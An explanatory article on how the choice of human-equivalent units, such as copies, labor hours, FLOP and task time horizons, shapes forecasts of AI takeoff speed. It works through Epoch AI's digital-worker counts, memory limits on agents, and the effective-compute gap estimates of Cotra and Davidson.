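# How the choice of human-equivalent units shapes conclusions about AI takeoff

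## What a takeoff argument claims and the units it is stated in

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence would go from roughly human level at research to far beyond it. Forecasters call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how much calendar time it takes. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design machines better than itself, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

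Forecasters now usually quantify AI takeoff in human terms, such as how many times faster than a person an AI works, or how many researchers' work a company's chips can do. Each number depends on a conversion into human units, so two people who convert differently can start from the same chips and predict very different takeoffs.

### The argument in its simplest form

People currently do most of the thinking in AI research. Once an AI can do that work, a company can use many copies of it (running instances of the model, each counted as one worker) to build better AI. Research speeds up, so AI improves faster, and the improved AI does the next round of research.

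*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, works through one version of the argument. It holds the stock of chips fixed, so every improvement has to come from software. If AI progress keeps accelerating anyway, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run a huge number of copies. The copies look for ways to make the software more efficient, and each gain in efficiency lets the chips run more copies.

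Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One copy writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Now suppose the difficulty rises more gently and the second doubling takes only three papers. Two copies write those in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the model reaches infinite progress at eight months. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether each doubling needs less or more than twice as many papers as the one before. Forecasters summarize this with the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency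 doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a more general model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even if AI took over all of AI research, progress could still slow down, either because ideas become harder to find or because the loop runs short of something else it needs. The toy model leaves out the second possibility because it assumes that two copies always write exactly twice as many papers as one, and that no copy waits for a colleague or for an experiment to finish.

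### From chips to capability

The simple argument relies on a chain of quantities that runs from chips to copies, labor, research effort, progress, and capability. Capability then feeds back into labor.

A language model runs on chips and reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations. Dividing the number of operations the chips can do per second by the number needed per token gives tokens per second. Dividing that by the number of tokens a single copy processes per second gives the number of copies the chips can run at once.

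Converting copies to labor is harder, because a running copy may not do the same amount of work as one human worker. Forethought warns that the first AIs able to do all of AI research might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how many "digital workers" AI companies could deploy, but it counts them only for tasks that AIs can already perform, so having more chips adds no workers for other tasks.

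Labor becomes research effort only when combined with other inputs, mainly the computing power used in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore merge human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing into a single quantity. Research effort produces a certain number of improvements per month, and these accumulate to make software more efficient. Software efficiency and training compute together determine what the AI can do.

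In the model, the strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its links, where a link's strength is the percentage change in its output for a one percent change in its input. If three links each pass on half of the percentage gain they receive, an eighth of the original gain comes out at the end. Because the strengths are multiplied, a large error in one link makes the forecast badly wrong even if the other two are right.

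### Serial and parallel work

Suppose a door needs three coats of paint, and each coat has to dry overnight. A hundred painters cannot finish that door any sooner than one can, but they can finish a hundred such doors in the time one painter takes to finish one. Applying the three coats is serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before it, while painting separate doors is parallel work, which people can divide among themselves.

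AI research contains both parallel and serial work. Trying a hundred settings of a training program is parallel, and choosing the next hundred based on the results is serial. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example of the difference. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

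More copies of an AI help with parallel work, but serial work needs faster copies, and some steps, such as waiting for paint to dry, take the same time however fast the worker is. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post on the AI Futures blog, separates speed, headcount and quality by imagining a company with 50 times as much serial time as an ordinary AI company, a workforce 50 times larger, and only world-class staff. Multiplying serial time by headcount gives 2,500 times the labor, but that figure leaves out the quality of the staff and treats one worker at 50 times normal speed as equivalent to 50 workers at normal speed. Researchers working in parallel also get in each other's way. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allows for this "stepping on toes" effect, which modelers usually express as a parallelization penalty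 (λ), the exponent by which research effort grows with the number of researchers.

### The four units

The serial speed multiple is how many times faster than a person one copy completes a series of steps that must be done in order. If a programmer needs ten hours to track down a fault by trying one repair after another, and a copy needs one hour, the multiple is 10. It describes a single copy, so it belongs to the link between copies and labor. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" partly by such a multiple: the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. They measure speed by the time taken to finish a task, not by the rate at which the AI writes or thinks. The two can differ a good deal. METR reports that AI agents finish sooner than people largely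 because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would write and revise.

Human-labor-hour equivalents measure an AI's work by the hours a person would need to do the same work, added up over all copies. If fifty copies each spend an hour fixing a different bug that would take a person four hours, they do 200 labor hours of work in one hour of clock time. The total doesn't show whether the work had to be done in order. Two hundred hours could be fifty unrelated fixes or a single design that would take one engineer five weeks.

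Some published figures look like labor hours but measure something else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full workday to the count.

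A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The unit measures chips, and people use it for both a total (FLOP) and a rate (FLOP/s). A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, so anyone who divides a daily total by a per-second rate without converting the units will be off by a factor of 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. FLOP becomes a human unit only when a forecaster divides it by a human quantity, such as an estimate of the arithmetic a brain does or the computing a model uses to do an hour of a person's work. Forecasters also measure the distance to human-level AI in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

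The task time horizon measures an AI's capability as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human times, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that METR expects the AI to succeed about half the time on tasks in the set that take a skilled person two hours. The AI might finish those tasks in ten minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone.

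None of these four units measures research effort or progress, which takeoff forecasts depend on most. Forecasters have to add assumptions to estimate either one from these units.

### Which human?

Three of the units depend directly on a comparison with a person, and so does FLOP once a forecaster converts it into workers. The human baseline is the particular person, working conditions and hours that the forecaster compares the AI with.

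METR's baseline is a skilled professional with about five years' experience on average who has never seen the task before. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might do it much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, adds that the people METR timed were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times shorter rather than longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their agents with the best coder in the company. In one of its calculations, Epoch AI uses a person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day.

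The choice of unit can change a result substantially. Suppose a copy finishes a repair in one hour, while the engineer who maintains the program would take three and a newcomer would take twelve. It is accurate to call the copy three times as fast as a person, using the engineer as the baseline, or twelve times as fast, using the newcomer. Working hours also affect the result. A copy that works at human speed but runs around the clock does three times as much in a day as someone on an eight-hour shift.

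### Ten times what?

"Ten times" can refer to an input to research (labor), a rate (progress per month) or a level (capability).

Ten times the labor rarely produces ten times the progress. A researcher might spend three days a week coding and two waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the same work takes a little over two days, so the research goes about two and a half times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a shortfall of this kind from their superhuman coder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to maintain the current pace, in which case the added labor would bring no acceleration. In the toy model's slowing case, the first doubling took two papers and the third took 18, so the company would need nine times its original labor to get the third doubling in the same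 two months as the first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland express the rate as a progress multiplier. If software progress that would take five weeks without help from post-2024 AI takes one week with it, the multiplier is 5. At a multiplier of 10, a year's worth of unaided progress would take a little over five weeks. People can misunderstand even a careful definition. When METR (2025) asked forecasters about a "3X acceleration of progress", it specified faster growth in effective compute, but some participants still seemed to have something else in mind.

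A tenfold rise in level could happen in a month or over ten years, so stating the rise doesn't tell us the speed. Tenfold rises are also not always equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's measure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, because tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs.

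Published figures mix these units. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merges 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, the median researcher in a staff poll reports about 4 times as much output with AI as without, and a model makes a small training program run about 52 times faster. Anthropic says the 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. All three numbers may be sound, but none of them is a rate of AI progress, so it would be a mistake, though not one Anthropic makes, to treat the largest as the speed of takeoff.

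### Three questions to put to a claim

If someone claims that AI will soon make AI research ten times faster, the "ten times" could refer to the speed of one copy of the AI, the combined labor of all copies, or the pace at which AI improves. Each of these claims would need different evidence.

When a takeoff argument compares AI to "a researcher", that researcher might be the best in the company or a contractor on their first day, and might work eight hours a day or twenty-four.

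Takeoff arguments also differ in what they hold fixed. Forethought holds the chips fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out any significant growth in computing power on both sides of their comparison. Cunningham and colleagues hold human labor and training compute constant when they ask whether acceleration can sustain itself. Observations from inside companies seldom hold anything fixed. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Their use of coding agents had risen too, but so had the computing power available to them.

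## Converting computing power into a number of workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This roughly 750-fold range comes far more from uncertainty about how much computing equals one person's day of work than from uncertainty about the number of chips. The same estimate puts OpenAI's total stock between 800,000 and 1.4 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a standard unit).

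### From chips to tokens

The middle estimate was 1.1 million H100 equivalents. About 44% of them, or 480,000, were running models, and the rest were used to train new models or run experiments. At full speed an H100 does about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, so 480,000 could do about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> a day. Chips running a language model fall well short of this because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumed they reach 5% to 30% of full speed, and arrived at around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day.

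The next step is to estimate how much computation each token takes. Producing a token takes about two operations (FLOP), a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each number in the model used in the calculation. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, its main model at the time, but Epoch AI guesses that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. That implies 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, and so somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

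A second estimate comes from usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI also compared this with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models were processing, and took the similarity as a sign that the estimate was about right. The similarity may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the 35 trillion may include tokens the models read as well as those they wrote. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that a later Google figure very likely counts both. If Google's models read eight tokens for every one they wrote, a ratio the article uses, they wrote only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion.

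### Three ways to divide by a person

To turn tokens into workers, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 182,000 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The second method starts from work GPT-5 has done. On software tasks from METR's test suite that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The headline figure of 7 million combines this method with the first.

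Epoch AI compared the result with an older method that divides computing power by that of a brain, without counting tokens. If each brain uses 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day would run about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

All three methods start from the same chips, so they differ only in how much computing they allow for each worker. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for 19 trillion tokens, each token costs about 530 billion FLOP, which makes it possible to put the three on one scale:

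| One worker's day | Tokens | FLOP | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 80 million |
| Eight hours of METR tasks, at GPT-5's token use | 800,000 to 8 million | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| A brain running for eight hours | – | 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 350,000 |
| A brain running for 24 hours | – | 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 116,000 |

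### Why the counts disagree

The brain-based count is 70 times smaller than the post's own estimate (7 million divided by 100,000). The post mistakenly says it is around 500 times smaller.

Working hours explain some of the remaining gap. In the two token methods, each worker works eight hours a day, while in the brain method, each brain runs around the clock. Chips that can run 116,000 brains nonstop can cover about 350,000 eight-hour shifts a day. With the same working hours, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 20.

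The 80 million figure treats one GPT-5 token as equal to one token of human thought. On that assumption, a copy that keeps pace with a thinking person generates about 8.4 tokens a second and uses about 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, less than half a percent of the brain figure. The gap may exist because a GPT-5 token carries much less thought than a person fits into the same time, or because most of a brain's activity goes to seeing, moving and other things that aren't part of a programmer's work.

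The METR tasks let us convert computing power into workers based on finished work. An hour of human thinking amounts to about 30,000 tokens, and GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many to do a task that takes a person an hour. But Epoch AI observes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take. The same chips might therefore amount to more than 80 million translators but only a few million programmers.

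The METR method also depends on the human baseline, and METR timed people who were new to the tasks. If someone familiar with the project could do a task in 20 minutes that took those people an hour, they could do 24 such tasks in an eight-hour day instead of eight, and the estimated number of workers would fall to between 0.8 million and 8 million.

These differences are enormous for a takeoff forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people combined. OpenAI's computing power is equivalent to ten times that many workers under the brain method and 8,000 times that many under the thinking-speed method.

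### Where the brain figure comes from

The usual source for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of its methods multiplies the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) each second by the number of operations needed to imitate each signal's effect. There are somewhere between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second, and each might take between 1 and 100 operations, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

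The headcount varies so widely across that range that it constrains very little. With 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day, OpenAI could run about 12 million brains at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s each, or about 1,200 at 10<sup>17</sup>. At 10<sup>21</sup> it could not run even one. The 7 million figure falls within this range of headcounts, so the brain method doesn't contradict the token methods. They seem to conflict only when someone quotes 10<sup>15</sup> without its uncertainty.

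Carlsmith's estimate is also conditional on having the right software. It is an estimate of how much hardware would be enough to run a program as good as the brain, which nobody knew how to write. The 100,000 figure is therefore a guess about a future system roughly as efficient as the brain, whereas the METR-based count describes a model OpenAI was already selling.

The number of workers also depends on which chip speed the forecaster uses. The 10<sup>25</sup> figure is what the chips actually achieve. A forecaster who used the manufacturer's rated speed instead would count each H100 as two brains and get nearly a million workers.

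### Inferring the chips from a training run

Forecasters who don't know how many chips a company has can estimate the number from a training run, assuming the chips that trained a model will also run it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for GPT-4. Training took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. They could therefore generate 3 million tokens a second at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token. Davidson assumed that each copy produces 10 tokens a second, close to the 8.4 in the thinking-speed method, and got 300,000 copies.

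Davidson expected the number of copies to grow about tenfold with each generation of models, because a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data, needs 100 times the computing to train but only ten times as much to write a token. GPT-5 would then have 3 million copies and GPT-6 would have 30 million.

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency gains cancel out the growth in model size, so the cost per token stays about the same while the number of chips keeps rising. This assumption is more generous than Davidson's rule and adds another factor of ten to the number of workers with every generation. Aschenbrenner suggested that the first AI able to do people's work would amount to perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

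This method is sensitive to details of the training run. If a company does the same training in half the time, it must have twice as many chips, and the headcount doubles. If training used only a tenth of the company's chips, the true headcount is ten times the estimate. A company with an AI that could do any remote job might also earn enough to rent chips from everyone else. The size of its own training run would then matter very little.

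Some of the largest headcounts come more from the assumed computing power than from the conversion. In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, Davidson considered a year in which AI developers use 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to run AI researchers that each need 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. That comes to about 3 trillion researchers, but it assumes hundreds of millions of times the computing power that OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025.

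### Counting agents in 2026

A year after the digital-worker estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counted AI agents on a different basis. Li and Bye started with projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. They calculated how many chips like Nvidia's GB300 manufacturers could build with it, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They counted each continuously running session of a model as one agent.

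Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page puts the result at 33 million to 171 million agents running the leading companies' best models. Because an agent can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, Li and Bye equate the agents' total hours with those of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

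Comparing the 171 million figure with the 7 million for 2025 does not give a growth rate. The newer figure covers the chips the whole world could receive over three years, and it is calculated as if all of them ran agents, with none left for training or experiments. If only 44% of them ran agents, which was OpenAI's share in 2025, the range would drop to between 15 million and 75 million. Li and Bye also count hours without adjusting for how much an agent gets done in an hour, though they note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies.

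Updating the estimate on the same basis requires figures for OpenAI's own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Another year at that pace would have raised the estimate from 7 million workers to about 28 million by October 2026, if each chip still supported the same number of workers.

Newer chips probably support more workers for the same FLOP/s. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the index was introduced because chips can improve much more at running models than their FLOP/s would suggest. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found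 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Scaling up an old headcount in line with raw computing power would therefore have given a number too low by a factor of about 1.8 after one year.

### Why memory limits the count

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the session's tokens so far. This fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. But when the model reads a prompt, the chips can fetch the parameters once and process all the prompt's tokens together, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

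Epoch AI calculated the performance of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds for every token. One fetch can serve many sessions, which is why companies run hundreds of sessions at once.

Each session still needs its own KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. At 8,000 tokens the cache takes up about 280 megabytes. At 128,000 tokens, which a long coding session can easily exceed, it takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 2,900 sessions of that length once the model is loaded. Reading the full memory takes 23 milliseconds, so if each read yields one token per session, each session gets at most about 43 tokens a second. Faster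 arithmetic would not raise either limit. Epoch AI fitted its model to real test runs and found that in practice the chips reached only about 30% of their rated memory speed.

The length of the input has a large effect on any headcount. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. At the speed of human thought, the first figure is equivalent to about 2.4 billion people thinking at once, and the last to about 60 million.

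Much of that drop comes from arithmetic, because this calculation has the chips read the whole input from scratch for every 1,000 tokens they write. Agents can avoid most of the rereading by keeping the cache from earlier steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95% of cache lookups succeed in a benchmark built from coding sessions. Long sessions like these now dominate the work that AI companies' chips do for customers. Keeping the cache saves a great deal of arithmetic but takes up memory for as long as the agent might need it, so memory comes to limit the number of agents.

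Tests of actual chips broadly support this. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured up to 2.83 times as much output from it, which the firm attributed to the extra memory. The GB300 also does arithmetic 50% faster, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, though neither improvement alone would be expected to nearly triple output. In a related test on agent sessions, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found a similar pair of chips nearly equal after adjusting for the cost of owning and running them. Extra memory can therefore let a chip run more agents without greatly increasing the number of agents per dollar.

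The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye based their count on memory shipments.

No fixed number of FLOP corresponds to one agent. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies substantially with the model and with what the agent is doing. A system can also run more agents if each is allowed to run more slowly. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, replays real coding sessions on a system and finds the largest number of agents it can sustain while each still meets a set speed.

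Epoch AI found that the world's total memory speed is growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and its total computing power by a factor of 3.4. If both trends continue, the limit will eventually move from memory speed back to computing power.

### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount depends on which model the chips are running, and a less capable model often allows a higher count. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware that could run 33 million to 171 million leading agents could instead run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. In working hours alone, those agents would equal 8 billion full-time employees, about as many as there are people on Earth.

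Forecasters must also decide whether to hold the standard of work fixed from year to year. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that paid for 7 million workers of GPT-5's quality in one year would pay for about 90 million the next. A forecaster who always counts the newest and best model will see much slower growth in the number of workers, though each worker will be able to do more.

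Most importantly, chips alone don't determine which jobs the workers can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch's general capability index, but none met its standard for an employee.

A headcount also leaves out cost, which is usually much lower for an AI than for a human on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for an hour's debugging it could complete, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

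## Using training compute to measure the distance to human-level AI

Forecasters also use FLOP to measure how far AI is from human level. They count the total computation used to train a model and estimate how many times more would produce an AI able to do all the thinking that people are paid to do.

### Effective compute

A company can get a better model by using more computation in training or by finding methods that get more out of each operation. Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy combines the two. For the largest training run,

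effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

If 2025 software needs a tenth of the computation that 2020 software needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP in 2020.

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If each of them doubles in a year, effective compute grows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8-fold, which is three doublings. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rate *g* of effective compute is

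g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent).

This works for rates measured in doublings or tenfold increases per year, but not for ordinary annual percentages, because three increases of 100% combine to make an increase of 700%, not 300%.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that software progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute grow about 31-fold a year, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (0.54 from spending, 0.17 from chips and 0.78 from software).

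The software figure is by far the least certain. Ho and colleagues used families of Meta's Llama models, trained with the same methods at different sizes, to measure how much computation alone improves a model, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to software. The estimated software gain was fourfold a year using one Llama family and twentyfold using another, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50.

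### Cotra's biological anchors

A distance also needs an endpoint. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to find one by comparing AI with biology. Her main method started from the brain's FLOP/s, which is uncertain by several factors of ten, and used it to guess the FLOP/s of an equally capable AI. The cost of training that AI is then

training FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples.

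Cotra called the middle term the horizon length. A model learning to predict the next word needs only a moment on each example. A model learning to run research projects might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether it had done well. (This is not the same as METR's task time horizon.)

Suppose an AI runs at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and needs 10<sup>14</sup> examples. At ten seconds per example, training takes 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. At a month per example, it takes 2.6 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, or 260,000 times as much, with no change to the brain estimate. Cotra's other anchors were even further apart, at about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the computation a brain does while growing up and about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP for that of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

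Cotra spread her probability across the anchors, then projected when growing training runs would meet the falling compute requirements. Davidson reports that this method gave a median date of 2053 for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks. His own model used the same training requirements but gave 2043, mostly because it allowed for AI speeding up progress before reaching human level.

### Davidson's gap

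Davidson also measured the distance from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He counted a task only if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as automated driving, could account for it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

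His best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or four tenfold steps. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, or about five steps. Comparisons of brain size with IQ suggested about two steps. He considered anything from one to eight steps plausible.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique of a draft, argues that much of this evidence measures the wrong thing. The relevant gap is the difference in difficulty between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks for an AI, and AI's progress through the human range at one game, such as Go, reveals little about that. The reviewer also considered several of the estimates to be lower bounds. If so, Davidson should have relied on the largest of them instead of choosing a value near the middle,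 and the gap is probably wider than he thought.

The time needed to close the gap is its size divided by the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson first assumed that AI gave researchers no help, and expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Growing by four orders of magnitude would then take eight years. At the recent rate of 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, it would take 2.7 years. His rate was lower partly because he assumed that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years, and partly because companies can't keep raising the share of the world's chips they devote to one training run.

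When Davidson added feedback from automated research and a growing economy to the model, his best-guess crossing time fell to about five years. Running the model with many combinations of inputs gave a median of 2.9 years, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Davidson calls this crossing "takeoff", but it ends at about the point where AI reaches human level, so it can't be compared directly with forecasts of what happens afterward. He expected the next stage, from human-level AI to AI far better than people at nearly everything, to take less than a year.

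### What a tenfold step is worth

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 software, training AI to automate 20% of tasks would take 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, and automating all of them would take 10<sup>36</sup>. He interpolated between these estimates. If the tasks are evenly spaced on a log scale, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 20% of them, so AI reaches 40% at 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, 60% at 10<sup>34</sup> and 80% at 10<sup>35</sup>.

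Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and found that scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This is some evidence that each tenfold increase in compute raises test scores by about the same amount. But equal gains on that scale don't necessarily allow AI to automate equal amounts of work. AI might become able to do many jobs at about the same capability level, and the last few might depend on skills that it can learn only from months-long examples.

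Suppose the first tenfold increase in training compute takes AI from 20% of tasks to 80%, and the remaining 20% of tasks take three more tenfold increases. The gap is still 10,000-fold, and at half a tenfold increase a year, closing it still takes eight years if AI doesn't speed up research. After two years, though, AI does 80% of tasks, instead of the 40% it would do if each increase added the same share. In Davidson's model, people who can leave 80% of tasks to AI get at least five times as much done, because they can concentrate on the rest. At 40%, they get at least 1.7 times as much done. If some of the work is AI research, AI should also reach human level sooner with the early jump.

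### Software gains that depend on scale

Multiplying software gains by hardware gains assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models of two designs, the transformer, which nearly all leading models use, and its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017 gives about 77 times.

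The size of a software gain depends on how much computation a company uses and on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when they are compared with ordinary transformers, because they are about twice as efficient as those at every size.

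The reviewer of Davidson's draft had raised the same problem, using speech recognition results in which the transformer's advantage grows with the 0.18 power of computation. Going from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP would make the advantage about 150 times larger, and a fixed multiplier would miss that. If training runs keep growing, this growing advantage would bring human-level AI closer. But it would tend to slow a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips stays fixed, because improvements that pay off mainly at larger scale would help less.

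The experiments used models thousands of times smaller than today's, and the estimates for larger models are extrapolations. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a tenfold gain in software as interchangeable with ten times as many chips.

### From effective compute to a workforce

Davidson's scale stops once AI can do every task. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, asks what further steps would buy. Greenblatt's median guess was that software progress would add about six tenfold steps in the first year after AI takes over AI research. A company could use them for more copies, faster copies or better copies, and he picked one mix that he thought feasible:

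| | At the start | Each tenfold step | After six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3 times | 20 million |
| Speed of each copy (person = 1) | 50 | 1.25 times | 200 |
| Copies × speed | 1 million | 3.75 times | 4 billion |
| Quality | About the 10th best human AI researcher | 20 times better in rank, or 1.2 standard deviations | Far above any human |

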